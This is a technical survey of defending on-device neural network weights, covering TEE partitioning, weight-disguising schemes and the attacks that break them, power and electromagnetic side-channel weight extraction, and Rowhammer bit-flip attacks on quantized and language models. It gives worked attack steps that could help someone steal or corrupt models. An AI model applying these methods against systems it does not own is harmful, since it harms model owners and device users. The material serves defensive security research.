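### Measuring what the exposed part gives away

Hiding every weight still leaves extraction through queries, so researchers judge a split by how much better an attacker does with the exposed part than with queries alone. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, simulate the theft as follows:

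1. The attacker takes a public network of the same design as the surrogate.
2. Wherever the device's own weights are exposed, the attacker copies them into the surrogate.
3. The attacker collects the device's labels for a small set of inputs, less than 1% of the size of the training set.
4. The attacker trains the surrogate on those labels and measures its accuracy on the original task.

Hiding all the weights leaves nothing to copy in step 2 and gives the black-box baseline, while exposing them all gives the white-box limit. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. They used BERT-Base, a language network with 110 million parameters, on MNLI, a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. The surrogate reached 45.8% with queries alone and 84.7% with all the weights, a ratio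 of 1.85, compared with 1 for a perfect split.

The same comparison works for membership inference, which tries to identify training records. Networks tend to respond differently to records they were trained on, and the values passed between layers can show this more clearly than the final label. Random guessing is right half the time, but the baseline is usually higher because labels also leak membership, as they did in tests by Abdollahi and colleagues. A model can therefore still have a serious leak through its labels even when the split adds no leakage.

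Some papers report ratios below 1 because the simulated attacker used the exposed weights badly, not because splitting the model protects it better than full isolation.

### Choosing which weights to hide

DarkneTZ, an early system from 2020, put a network's last layers in TrustZone. Those layers turn general features into a decision and often reveal the most about training records. Serdab hid the first layers instead. Both systems left entire layers readable, as did VECODI, which kept only the last three layers secret. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) attacked the existing partition schemes and found them insecure. The best place to divide a network also varied between models and datasets, so a developer can't follow a fixed rule.

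The number of hidden weights is a poor guide to security. Sun and colleagues hid four deep layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. This covered more than 85% of the parameters but still didn't protect the model. Their own method, TensorShield, needed to hide only about 8%. It works with tensors, here meaning individual arrays of weights, and gives each a score:

I = (1/n) Σ (∂L/∂w · Δw) × (1 − cos(A_private, A_public))

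The first factor estimates how much the latest training updates Δw to the tensor's n weights changed the loss L. Averaging over the weights stops large tensors from scoring highly just because of their size. In the second factor, A is a map of the image areas that influence the network's decision at that tensor. If the private and public networks have the same map, the cosine is 1 and the score is zero, because a thief already has an equivalent tensor.

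TensorShield hides tensors, starting with the highest-scoring, until a simulated surrogate is at most one percentage point more accurate than the black-box baseline. To limit membership inference, it compares each layer's behaviour on training records and on other records, then masks only the outputs that differ noticeably. It processes each hidden tensor either on the TEE's CPU or, in disguised form, on the normal world's processor, whichever is faster.

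Sun and colleagues compared TensorShield with two systems that protect every layer. Occlumency runs the whole model in the TEE, while GroupCover disguises the weights and computes with them on the GPU. They tested on the HiKey960, a phone-class board with a GPU, and on a Raspberry Pi without GPU acceleration. The figures are averages over several networks and datasets.

| Board | Compared with | Speed-up | Energy saved |
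|---|---|---|---|
| HiKey960 | GroupCover | 5.85 times | 58.66% |
| HiKey960 | Occlumency | 4.32 times | 69.86% |
| Raspberry Pi 3B+ | GroupCover | 1.74 times | 34.23% |
| Raspberry Pi 3B+ | Occlumency | 2.11 times | 32.07% |

The paper's headline figures, 5.85 times and 58.66%, depend on comparison with a slow competitor, GroupCover. For ResNet-18 on small CIFAR-100 images, GroupCover took 0.926 seconds, about three times as long as running everything in the TEE (0.299 seconds). TensorShield took 0.124 seconds, so it was 2.4 times as fast as the TEE-only run. It used 7% more energy than running the model unprotected on the HiKey960's GPU, and 61% more than running it unprotected on the Raspberry Pi's CPU.

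Model extraction was 1.03 times as accurate against TensorShield as against full isolation, and membership inference was 1.00 times as accurate. However, Sun and colleagues selected the tensors to protect by simulating the same kind of attack they later used to test the result. As with TT-SEAL's partly encrypted models, a better attack might extract more information from the readable weights. For larger images, TensorShield also runs hidden tensors on the GPU in disguised form, so its security depends on the disguise.

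*No Privacy Left Outside* proposes TEESlice, which splits the model before training. The developer adds small private slices to a public network and trains only the slices. The TEE holds the slices, so the only weights outside it are ones that were already public. TEESlice had about a tenth of the computing overhead of shielding the whole model, with comparable security. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed the approach further to defend against attackers who have public pretrained models.

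The slices have to learn the whole private task, which affects accuracy. In *Amulet*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that TEESlice lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.7% to 71.5% but raised AlexNet's from 55.6% to 60.1%. Sun and colleagues object that TEESlice doesn't help a developer who wants to protect an already trained model as it is.

### Disguising the weights

A different approach exposes all the large weight matrices but disguises them first. Most of a network's work is matrix multiplication, and the TEE can cheaply undo some disguises after the multiplication. Suppose a layer has two inputs and three outputs, with

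x = (1, 2) and W = [3 1 2; 1 4 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The correct result is xW = (5, 9, 2). The TEE multiplies the three columns by secret factors of 2, 3 and 4, then moves the third column to the front. The normal world receives

W̃ = [8 6 3; 0 2 12]

The GPU computes xW̃ = (8, 10, 27) and returns the result to the TEE. The TEE divides these numbers by 4, 2 and 3 to get (2, 5, 9), then moves the first number to the end to get (5, 9, 2). For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the GPU does 589,824 multiplications, while the TEE does only 768 divisions and some copying.

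In this example the input x is visible. To hide it, the TEE can add random noise m = (3, 1) and send (4, 3). The normal world returns (32, 30, 48). The TEE subtracts the effect of the noise, mW̃ = (24, 20, 21), to recover (8, 10, 27).

**TSQP** suits quantized models because it keeps only the quantization scales secret. The int8 values can stay outside the TEE, which applies the scales to the results. In the example, TSQP rescales the columns but doesn't shuffle them.

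Northeastern University's *ShadowNet* transforms the computationally heavy linear layers and sends them to the accelerator, with noise added to their inputs. The TEE restores each result and applies the activation function before the next layer. Data therefore has to cross between the TEE and the accelerator at every layer, and the TEE needs new noise. Sun and colleagues report that ShadowNet increased running time on the HiKey960 by 160% for MobileNet and 150% for ResNet. GroupCover divides the work in the same way but replaces ShadowNet's fixed transformation with a random one that mixes weights together.

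**Amulet** avoids these repeated crossings by keeping the data disguised from the first layer to the last. It multiplies the input X and the weights W on both sides by random matrices:

X̃ = P X Q₁ and W̃ = Q₁⁻¹ W Q₂

When the normal world multiplies the two, Q₁ and its inverse cancel, leaving P(XW)Q₂. The next layer's weights begin with Q₂⁻¹, so Q₂ cancels in the same way. Activation functions don't work on mixed values, so Amulet changes the mixing into a shuffle, applies the function and mixes the values again. The TEE handles only the input and the final output.

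Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with Intel's SGX and an Nvidia GPU. Inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on the unprotected GPU, but it was 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything in the TEE. Disguising the models increased ResNet-18 from 42.7 to 56.4 MB and almost tripled ResNet-50, from 90.1 to 265.5 MB.

These overheads would probably be worse on an embedded board. The original models used float-32, and random mixing turns int8 weights into arbitrary real numbers. An int8 ResNet-18 takes about 11 MB, so the disguised version is about five times as large. Mao and colleagues also report that Amulet was about 2.2 times as fast as TSQP, but they ran TSQP in floating point, which removes the benefit of its integer design.

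Amulet also needs fresh random masks for each inference. Preparing them took 0.006 seconds for ResNet-18 and 0.72 seconds for GPT-2-small, a language model. The latency figures exclude this time because the device can prepare masks while idle. A camera that takes occasional pictures has plenty of idle time, but a chat model runs an inference for every token, so a 100-token reply from GPT-2-small would need 72 seconds of preparation.

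### Matching disguised columns to a public model

Scaling and shuffling leave each column's direction unchanged, so an attacker can undo the shuffle by matching each exposed column to the public column closest in direction. In the example, the original column (3, 1) became (6, 2). Suppose the corresponding column in the public network, before fine-tuning, was (3.1, 0.9). Its cosine similarity to the exposed column is 0.999, compared with 0.51 for another public column, (0.9, 4.1). The matching column is 0.51 times as long as the exposed one, so the attacker multiplies (6, 2) by 0.51 to get (3.06, 1.02), which is close to the secret (3, 1). A little training on the device's answers can correct most of the remaining error.

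Unrelated columns can look alike by chance when each has only two numbers. Real columns have hundreds or thousands, so unrelated ones rarely point the same way and the right match is easy to identify. The method works because fine-tuning usually changes a pretrained network only slightly.

The GroupCover paper used this similarity to break ShadowNet and Soter, which multiplies each layer by a secret number. A later attack, ArrowMatch, used it against shuffled and rescaled language models. The ArrowMatch paper also proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which changes the columns' directions by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each column before shuffling. Mao and colleagues reported that inference took about 1.5 times as long with ArrowCloak as with TSQP.

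### The four operations that fail

Zhou and colleagues showed that many of these schemes use only four operations. Any efficient combination of the four can be written as

W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π

| Operation | Change to the weights | What the attacker can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, Π | Reorders the columns | Every column, in the wrong place |
| Scaling, D | Multiplies each column by a number | The direction of every column |
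| Sparse mask, S | Changes a small share of the weights | Nearly all the weights in each column |
| Low-rank mask, L | Adds noise in a few fixed directions | The part of each column at right angles to the noise |

These limits exist because the mask must be quick to remove. Adding independent noise to every weight would hide the matrix, but the TEE would have to multiply the input by a noise matrix as large as W, which takes as much computation as the original multiplication. A low-rank mask takes little computation to remove because its noise occupies few directions, for example 2 out of 768 in BERT-Base, but this leaves the other 766 without noise.

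Collapse, Zhou and colleagues' attack, combines these leaks. It benefits from regular changes to the secret keys, because the original weights stay the same while the noise varies. Many schemes make such changes to stop an attacker learning from repeated observations. With four or more disguised copies of a matrix, Collapse can line up their columns and separate the noise from the shared weights. It then matches the result to the public network and trains it on a small set of labelled data.

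The table shows the surrogate's accuracy. The last column is for the researchers' proposed repair.

| Model and task | Queries only | TSQP | ArrowCloak | No protection | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 68.4% | 89.4% | 89.8% | 90.4% | 53.4% |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 45.8% | 84.5% | 83.6% | 84.7% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 51.2% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 66.9% |
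| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 72.4% | 90.2% | 88.5% | 91.4% | 74.7% |
| Average of all tests | 62.5% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 62.2% |

ViT-Base is an image network, the Qwen models are small language models, and SST-2 is a benchmark for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. TSQP and ArrowCloak gave almost no protection against Collapse. Combining all four operations gave little more protection, with an average surrogate accuracy of 90.0%.

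The query-only baseline may be too weak, though. Guessing on SST-2 is right about half the time, so the 51.2% surrogate had learned almost nothing from its share of the data. A more capable query-only attacker would narrow the gap, but the broken schemes would still fail, because Collapse came within about a point of the unprotected model on average.

### Noise that repeats

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) identifies a separate weakness, which doesn't depend on a public model, in the noise that a TEE adds to hide a layer's input. Calculating the noise's effect, mW̃, takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE was meant to avoid. A common shortcut is to store a few noise vectors with their effects and combine them in new random proportions each time.

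All the combinations lie in the space spanned by the stored vectors. With ten stored vectors and inputs thousands of numbers long, the noise covers at most ten of the thousands of possible directions. An attacker who records enough traffic can identify these directions and remove the noise. Saini and colleagues used this attack on TransLinkGuard, which shuffles a language model's weights, and recovered the secrets of one Llama 3 8B layer in about six minutes.

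The shortcut also defeats a check against tampering. Soter and TSQP can mix test inputs with the real data and compare the returned results with known answers. If the TEE builds its tests from a few stored vectors, the attacker can recognise the tests, return correct results for them and falsify everything else. Fresh noise prevents both attacks, but the TEE has to compute its effect each time or prepare it in advance, as Amulet does.

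### Proposed repairs and their cost

Zhou and colleagues propose two additions to the four operations. The first mixes columns, so that each exposed column is a weighted sum of two originals and points in a different direction from both. The second mixes the rows in a similar way and makes a matching change to the input, so that the two cancel out during multiplication. Both use matrices made mostly of zeros, so the TEE can apply and undo the mixing quickly.

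With the repair, Collapse did no better on average than queries alone. But this average includes tests where using the exposed weights made the surrogate less accurate, such as BERT-Base on MNLI, where accuracy fell from 45.8% to 35.9%. A sensible attacker would try both methods and keep the better surrogate, which would average 65.6% over the nine tests, about three points above the query-only baseline. Even with the repair, Collapse gained almost 16 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B on SST-2.

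Zhou and colleagues didn't adapt Collapse to the repair, and they say they don't claim universal security. An attacker could look for pairs of public columns that add up to an exposed one. A matrix with 768 columns has 294,528 pairs, few enough to test them all. Row mixing would make the search harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

The repair takes about as long to run as ArrowCloak, at 903 milliseconds for one block of BERT-Base compared with 923. The GPU computed for only about 5 of the 903 milliseconds, and the rest went into disguising, moving and restoring data. The prototype ran Python inside an SGX enclave, so better software could be much faster. Even so, a fast accelerator helps little if the TEE spends most of the time handling its inputs and outputs.

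Mao and colleagues answer the matching attacks with a proof that Amulet's disguised model reveals no information about the original weights or the network's intermediate values, but their own formulas contradict this. For GELU, a common activation function in language models, the GPU has to work on the true intermediate values, shuffled among added zeros, so an attacker can read the values but not their positions.

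The exposed weights also leak information. In each attention head, part of a language model's layer, multiplying two of the exposed matrices gives N⁻¹(W_v W_o)N, which has the same eigenvalues (a set of numbers characteristic of a matrix) as the secret product W_v W_o. Neither leak is a working attack, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test Amulet, but Amulet's security remains unproven.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) proposes ConvShatter, a lower-overhead way to disguise image networks. It subtracts a random pattern from each filter, adds decoy filters and shuffles them all. On AlexNet with CIFAR-10, it kept 73.5% of the researchers' baseline throughput, compared with 57% for GroupCover. The paper reports that extraction reached only 0.56 times the black-box baseline, which again suggests that the attack was weak.

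ConvShatter's efficient version also subtracts the same pattern from every filter in a layer. An attacker could subtract one exposed filter from another to cancel the pattern, then compare the remaining difference between the two original filters with differences between filters in the public network. Zheng and colleagues compared only individual filters, not these differences. Their paper is an unfinished draft, with a placeholder next to its main overhead figure.

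Sun and colleagues argue that splitting will remain useful even with newer TEEs, because these still compute more slowly than a device's accelerator. TZ-LLM and FlexServe weaken that argument because they extend protection to the NPU. After the first token, they slow language models far less than Amulet does, and they expose no weights to the normal world. However, they require control over the board's firmware and NPU driver, which many developers don't have. For those developers, TEESlice has the clearest security argument, provided they can retrain the model and the TEE uses fresh noise for the values it sends out.

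## Weights leaking through power use and electromagnetic emissions

Encryption and trusted execution environments can keep other software away from a model's weights, but the processor still has to multiply by them. Each multiplication switches transistors, and the current they draw depends on the numbers being multiplied. An attacker who has the device can record the current with a small resistor in the supply line, or its magnetic field with a coil held over the chip. A recording of one run is called a trace, and a few hundred traces can be enough to work out a weight.

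### Ranking candidate weights

A chip uses most of its switching energy when bits change between 0 and 1. If a register starts at zero, storing a result with more 1 bits takes more power, as the Hamming-weight model describes. If the register already holds a number, attackers use the Hamming-distance model, which counts the bits that flip.

Correlation power analysis uses these models to test guesses. The attacker feeds the network known inputs, records the power for each one, and predicts the number of one bits that each candidate weight would produce. The best candidate is the one whose predictions h rise and fall most closely with the readings p:

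r = Σ (h − h̄)(p − p̄) / √( Σ (h − h̄)² · Σ (p − p̄)² )

Here h̄ and p̄ are the averages. Suppose the secret weight is 5 and the rest of the chip adds a constant 10 units of power.

| Input x | Power reading | One bits in 3x | One bits in 5x | One bits in 7x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 15 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Correlation r | | −0.29 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

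Real readings are noisy, so the right candidate leads by less and the attacker needs more traces.

In this example, weights of 5 and 10 would tie, because doubling a binary number only shifts its bits. The tie breaks once the accumulator holds an earlier result. With a running total of 1 and an input of 3, a weight of 5 gives 16, which has a single 1 bit, while a weight of 10 gives 31, which has five. Attackers therefore often guess a neuron's first two weights together and then continue one weight at a time.

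Quantization makes the search for a weight much easier. An int8 weight has only 256 possible values, and a pair has 65,536. A float-32 weight has about 4.3 billion possible bit patterns, half of them between −2 and 2, so attackers usually search at lower precision. In *Make Shuffling Great Again*, Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) tested only the 401 values from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.01.

### What attackers have recovered

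CSI NN (Batina et al., 2019) started this line of research with an attack on a Cortex-M3 that also worked on an 8-bit ATmega328P. The researchers used timing to identify the activation functions, inspected the traces visually to count layers and neurons, and used correlation to find the weights.

More recent attacks have worked on newer chips and more precise weights. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered every bit of a float-32 weight. They first loaded random known weights onto a device they controlled, recorded 50,000 traces and learned what the power use looks like for each Hamming weight. On the target, they searched coarsely, then compared neighbouring float-32 values.

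*Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) attacked an int8 network built with ordinary embedded tools. Two other studies measured unprotected hardware before testing defences or design changes. *ShuffleV* (Narkthong, Luo and Xu, 2025) used Ibex, a small open-source RISC-V processor, and *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) used multipliers built on an FPGA.

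| Study | Hardware | Traces | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puškáč and colleagues | Cortex-M4 | a few hundred | single weights, to two decimal places |
| Fillo and colleagues | Cortex-M4 | 171, plus 50,000 for profiling | one, exactly, with 99% success |
| Casalino and colleagues | Cortex-M4 | under 50,000 | 34 of 35 int8 weights |
| Narkthong and colleagues | Ibex on an FPGA | 150–670 per weight | 5 of 5 |
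| Brosch and colleagues | one multiplier on an FPGA | about 20,000 | 2 int8 weights |

The attack was easier in these experiments than it would be on a finished product. Fillo and colleagues profiled and attacked the same physical board, so they didn't face differences between two chips. Their firmware also did floating-point arithmetic in software, which spreads each multiplication over many instructions and probably leaks more than the chip's own floating-point unit would.

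Casalino and colleagues targeted 35 of the 160 weights in the first layer. For each one, they gave the attack the correct values of the weights before it. A real attacker would have to use their own guesses for those values, and a wrong guess could cause errors in later ones.

### Copying a whole network

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same method could recover every layer of a trained network. They simulated an attacker who sees the Hamming weight or distance without noise. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten traces to find an AES key, but on an eight-layer image network with about 550,000 float-16 weights, the attacker still got some weights wrong after 150,000 traces.

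Rounding is one reason an attacker may be unable to tell candidate weights apart. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring float-16 values are about 0.008 apart, so adding either 0.002 or 0.003 to 8 gives 8. Two candidate weights that produce those products therefore leave identical traces. Data also varies less in the deeper layers, which gives the attacker fewer distinct inputs for comparing candidates. Real photographs worked much better than random pixels because they kept the data in those layers more varied.

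An attacker who only wants a working copy can tolerate small errors. In the noise-free simulation, 5,000 traces were enough to match the eight-layer network's accuracy, and 20,000 were enough for VGG-11. Even 200,000 traces were not enough for ResNet-18, and that attempt cost more than $5,000 in computing.

Noise made the attack far harder. Qaiss and colleagues simulated 12.24 million traces from a trained EfficientNet-B0, matching the noise level to that of BarraCUDA, a 2025 attack on an edge GPU. They recovered 33.9% of the 864 weights in the first layer and five of the 288 (1.74%) in the second. At 30 inferences a second, recording that many traces would take nearly five days.

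This is good evidence that a large float-16 network isn't easy to steal from a GPU, but weaker evidence about a small int8 model on a microcontroller. A GPU does many operations at once, whereas the Cortex-M4 attacks needed only hundreds or thousands of traces. Int8 networks also add their products exactly in a 32-bit accumulator, which avoids the rounding problem. Qaiss and colleagues didn't test integer models and suggest that these may be easier to attack.

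An attacker can also benefit from stealing only part of a model. When Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered and retrained the rest, they needed less training data to match the original's accuracy. Adversarial examples made on this copy also fooled the original more often than those made on an ordinary surrogate.

### Masking

Masking splits each secret value into random shares. A device could store the weight 5 as 130 and −125 for one inference, then as 17 and −12 for the next. It multiplies each share by the input and keeps two separate running totals. Each total depends on the random split as well as the weight, so the attacker can't predict either total's Hamming weight. In practice the numbers wrap around at a fixed size, which makes each share look uniformly random.

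Multiplication and addition can be done on each share separately, but activation functions can't. ReLU, the most common one, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying it to the shares 130 and −125 gives 130 and 0, which add up to 130 instead of 5. Masked hardware needs special circuits for this step and a steady supply of random numbers.

The published overheads for masking come from FPGA accelerators. For an early design that masked parts such as the adders and the ReLU, Puškáč and colleagues report twice the latency and 2.7 times as many lookup tables. A later version masked the whole network and took 5.9 times the area. Narkthong and colleagues give its added latency as 3.5%, but Puškáč and colleagues say 3.5 times. The percentage seems more likely, since designers usually accept that much extra area to keep the speed up. Software on a microcontroller would have to process the shares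 one after another, so masking would probably slow it down more.

The security proofs for masking assume that a device leaks only in the ways they cover. Another masked design, based on modular arithmetic, later failed against an attack that used power leakage caused by heat. Attackers can also use higher-order attacks, which combine readings from several shares. Brosch and colleagues knew of no such attacks on neural networks, but Qaiss and colleagues cite *Kraken*, a 2026 paper on higher-order electromagnetic attacks on these networks.

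### Shuffling the multiplications

Shuffling does the multiplications in a new random order for every inference. The attacker no longer knows which weight produced which part of the trace, although the numbers themselves aren't hidden. If a neuron has seven inputs, a given multiplication is in the expected place only one time in seven. The correlation falls accordingly, and the number of traces needed grows with roughly the square of the number of positions, so the attacker needs about 49 times as many in this case.

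The usual way to produce a random order is the Fisher–Yates algorithm. It goes through a list from the last item to the second, and at each position i it swaps that item with one at a random position j:

j = r mod (i + 1)

where r is a random number. Ganesan and colleagues showed that the division needed for the remainder leaks through power use. An attacker can read j from the trace, undo every swap and put the multiplications back in order.

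Puškáč and colleagues changed the calculation so that the division reveals something else. For each position, the device stores two secret numbers, s₁ and s₂, whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by i + 1. It draws a second random number r′ and computes

t = (r · s₁ + r′ · (i + 1)) mod (i + 1)

j = t · s₂ mod (i + 1)

For i + 1 = 7, suitable secrets are 3 and 5, since 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. If r = 10 and r′ = 4, the first sum is 58 and t is 2. Then 2 × 5 = 10, which gives j = 3, the same as r mod 7. The second line uses Blakely's method, which replaces division with doubling, addition and subtraction.

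The new shuffle takes 2.5 to 3.4 times as long as the ordinary one, but shuffling is a small part of inference time. Replacing the ordinary shuffle with the new one added 4% to the total running time with 100 neurons per layer and 0.49% with 1,000. Compared with no protection, the new shuffle added 4–10%. The secret numbers, at two bytes each, would take about 4 KB for 1,000 inputs.

In a test on a Cortex-M4, 50,000 traces revealed only the sign of the target weight, while a few hundred were enough without protection. The network had just seven inputs, which helps the attacker because there are few positions to shuffle.

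However, the test used ordinary correlation analysis, not the reordering attack that the new algorithm is meant to stop, and the argument that it stops that attack seems to have a gap. Puškáč and colleagues accept that an attacker may learn t and rely on s₂ to hide j. But s₂ appears to stay the same from one inference to the next, so equal values of t give equal values of j. In the example, t = 2 always means j = 3. The first swap decides which multiplication comes last, so an attacker could group traces by their first t, and the last multiplication in every trace in a group would use the same weight. Puškáč and colleagues estimate that guessing all the secret numbers for a 20-input layer would take about a million years, but this attack wouldn't require guessing them all at once. Changing the secret numbers before every inference would fix this but take extra time.

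One scheme that needs less computation has already failed because its timing is visible. MACPruning, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2025, skips each less important pixel at random half the time, which shifts the later multiplications. Casalino and colleagues built their own version, since the original code wasn't public, and recovered only 3 of 25 important weights with ordinary analysis. But important pixels, less important pixels that were processed, and skipped pixels left patterns of different shapes and lengths in the trace. By cutting out the important multiplications and lining them up, they recovered 24 of the 25. They also recovered all ten of the less important weights they targeted, because these leaked during the multiplication that followed. They argue that removing the code branches that reveal the pixel type wouldn't save the scheme, because the device would still process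 every important pixel each time.

### Shuffling instructions in the processor

ShuffleV moves the shuffling into the processor, so existing programs need no changes. The processor loads several upcoming instructions into a small buffer and randomly picks one whose inputs are ready. It tracks which instructions need results from others, and spare registers let it reorder instructions that conflict only because they use the same register name.

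Narkthong and colleagues tested it against electromagnetic attacks on a sum of five inputs multiplied by five weights, using up to a million traces.

| Processor | Slowdown on this sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ibex | – | all five weights found with 150–670 traces each |
| Secure Ibex (inserts dummy instructions) | 37.5% | all five found with 10,000–37,000 |
| ShuffleV, buffer of four | 13.7% | first four narrowed to five candidates each; fifth not found |
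| ShuffleV, buffer of four plus dummy instructions | 41.8% | none found |

Secure Ibex failed because its dummy instructions changed the length of each run. Narkthong and colleagues kept only traces of similar length, and most of these lined up again.

ShuffleV protects the first four weights poorly. With five candidates for each weight, an attacker could check at most 625 combinations against the network's output. Narkthong and colleagues attribute this weakness to a trigger signal that marked the exact start of the calculation and left little room for shuffling before these weights. A real attacker wouldn't have this signal, but many neurons start their own sums, which may leave recognisable patterns. The claim that all later weights are safe is based only on the fifth weight.

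The buffer of four slowed inference by 9–13% on six complete image networks, from MobileNetV2 to ResNet50. In a separate test with a small network, energy per inference rose about 14%, from 3.24 to 3.69 millijoules. The logic of the whole test system, of which the processor core is only about half, grew by 23%. The bigger obstacle for most developers is that ShuffleV has to be built into the chip.

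### Parallel multipliers

An accelerator that does many multiplications at once gets some protection without extra hardware. Brosch and colleagues studied a common layout in which every multiplier receives the same input but holds a different weight. The chip's power use reflects the combined activity of all the multipliers, so the attacker has to try to isolate one multiplier's share.

Extra traces average out random noise but not the activity of the other multipliers, because they respond to the same input as the target. A wrong candidate weight can therefore match the total better than the right one. In simulations without measurement noise, this happened at about 15 multipliers. On a real FPGA, the attack failed with eight, even with 100,000 traces and the chip slowed to 1 MHz for clearer measurements.

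Brosch and colleagues therefore recommend masking or shuffling for accelerators that do fewer than about 15 multiplications at once. Shuffling adds less overhead, while masking suits products that need a formal security proof. A threshold of 15 is safer for design than eight, because an attacker with better equipment could reduce the noise that helped protect the weights on the FPGA. An ordinary microcontroller core does only one or two multiplications at a time, so parallelism gives it almost no protection. An Ethos-U55, with 32 to 256 multipliers, is well above the threshold, but the result applies only where the multipliers share an input.

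When multipliers process different inputs, their activity behaves more like random noise, which an attacker can overcome by taking more measurements. Yoshida and colleagues extracted weights from an array of nine such multipliers. In some convolution layers, an attacker can also set all inputs but one to zero, as Gongye and colleagues did, so that only one weight affects the result.

The study covers the power use or emissions of the whole chip, but not attackers who hold a fine electromagnetic probe over part of the circuit, perhaps after removing the chip's packaging. For such an attack to work, the probe would have to pick up no more than about 15 multipliers at once in theory, and no more than four on the tested FPGA. BarraCUDA, which also used electromagnetic emissions, partly succeeded against a highly parallel GPU, which is a reason not to rely on parallelism alone. A developer who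 expects attackers with fine probes would still need masking or shuffling on a large accelerator.

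## Corrupted weights in memory

An attacker who can't read a model's weights may still be able to change them. Each weight is stored as a short row of bits, and a stray particle, a failing memory cell or a deliberate electromagnetic pulse can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. A given flip does the same damage whether it was accidental or deliberate, but accidents hit bits at random, while attackers target the bits that do the most damage when flipped.

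### One flipped bit

Flipping the top bit of an int8 weight changes it by 128, so 5 becomes −123. At a weight scale of 0.005, the real weight falls by 0.64, from 0.025 to −0.615. The layer's sum also falls by 0.64 if the weight's input is 1, but doesn't change if the input is 0.

Biases stay at 32 bits because they share the accumulator's scale, where one step was worth 0.00005 in the earlier example. Flipping bit 30, the second from the top, changes the bias by

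2³⁰ × 0.00005 ≈ 53,700

If the layer's outputs run from −1.00 to 1.55, a flip in any of the top 16 bits of the bias pushes the result out of that range, and the software clips it to one end. Even the lowest of these, bit 16, is worth about 3.3, more than the width of the range. The layer adds the bias to every output in its channel, so the entire channel sticks at one value whatever the camera captures.

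Researchers have generally regarded quantization as protection against bit flips, mainly because a flip can change a float-32 weight far more than an int8 weight. For example, flipping the top exponent bit of the float-32 weight 0.374 turns it into about 1.3 × 10³⁸. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) cites work by Hong and colleagues in which one well-chosen flip reduced a float-32 network's accuracy by more than 90%.

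*From Arithmetic to Logic* puts the same idea into a formula. Let y be a layer's correct output, y′ its output with corrupted integer weights w′, and S the scale. Then *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives the expected squared error as

E[(y′ − y)²] = S² Σ xᵢ² Var(w′ᵢ) + S² (Σ xᵢ (E[w′ᵢ] − wᵢ))²

The first term measures how much the corrupted weights vary, and the second measures any average shift from the correct values. An int8 weight is never more than 255 steps from its correct value, so both terms are bounded. But the formula assumes the scale and zero point are intact, and it has no term for the bias.

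Even int8 weights are safe only from random bit flips, not targeted ones. Breier and colleagues cite an attack in which Rakin and colleagues used gradients to find the most harmful bits and reduced a quantized network's accuracy to nearly zero with about 13 flips. The attacker has to know the weights and flip exactly the chosen bits, which is hard to do in real memory.

### Aiming at the 32-bit values

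*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) presents CoarseHammer, an attack that targets the few arrays a quantized model keeps at high precision. It can use a flip in any bit of those arrays. The attacker must know the network's layout, but not its weights or training data.

To find these targets, the researchers flipped one random bit at a time in six int8 networks, including versions of the three from MLPerf Tiny. A flip in the median int32 bias array typically changed the raw class scores roughly 8 to 110 times as much as a flip in the median int8 array (65 to 12,000 times in expected squared change). In ResNet-18, the median flip in a high-precision array lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while the median flip in an int8 array had no effect.

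Random errors rarely hit the arrays of 32-bit values, which hold between 0.2% and 9.7% of the six networks' parameter bits. Up to 64 random flips across all parameters barely changed the median accuracy of five networks. The sixth, the keyword spotter DS-CNN, fell to chance accuracy in a third of runs. It has the largest share of 32-bit values, so a single random flip has about a one-in-ten chance of hitting one.

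Abumandour and colleagues then confined the flips to the high-precision arrays and assumed ideal placement, so every bit they picked flipped. Each of the six networks fell to chance accuracy within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs. They also attacked four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, mainly targeting normalisation weights. Each language model fell to chance accuracy within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs. The median successful run needed at most 24 flips on any of the ten models, and two to four on ResNet-8, ResNet-18, DenseNet121 and DS-CNN.

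Using fewer bits for the weights doesn't protect against CoarseHammer, because the biases stay at 32 bits. The attack succeeded in 98.7% of runs on a 4-bit ResNet-8 and 96% on a 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B. One-bit weights do hinder attacks that search for the best weight bits to flip, raising the average number of flips needed on ResNet-20 from 28 to 541, but they leave CoarseHammer's targets unchanged.

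The researchers flipped real bits using Rowhammer, in which a program reads some rows of DRAM so often that charge leaks from cells in nearby rows. The program needs no permission to write to those cells. They ran the whole attack on an Intel desktop with current software and memory that has a built-in Rowhammer defence. The table shows median accuracy after the 16-page version of the attack.

| Model | Before | After | Chance accuracy |
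|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 78.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
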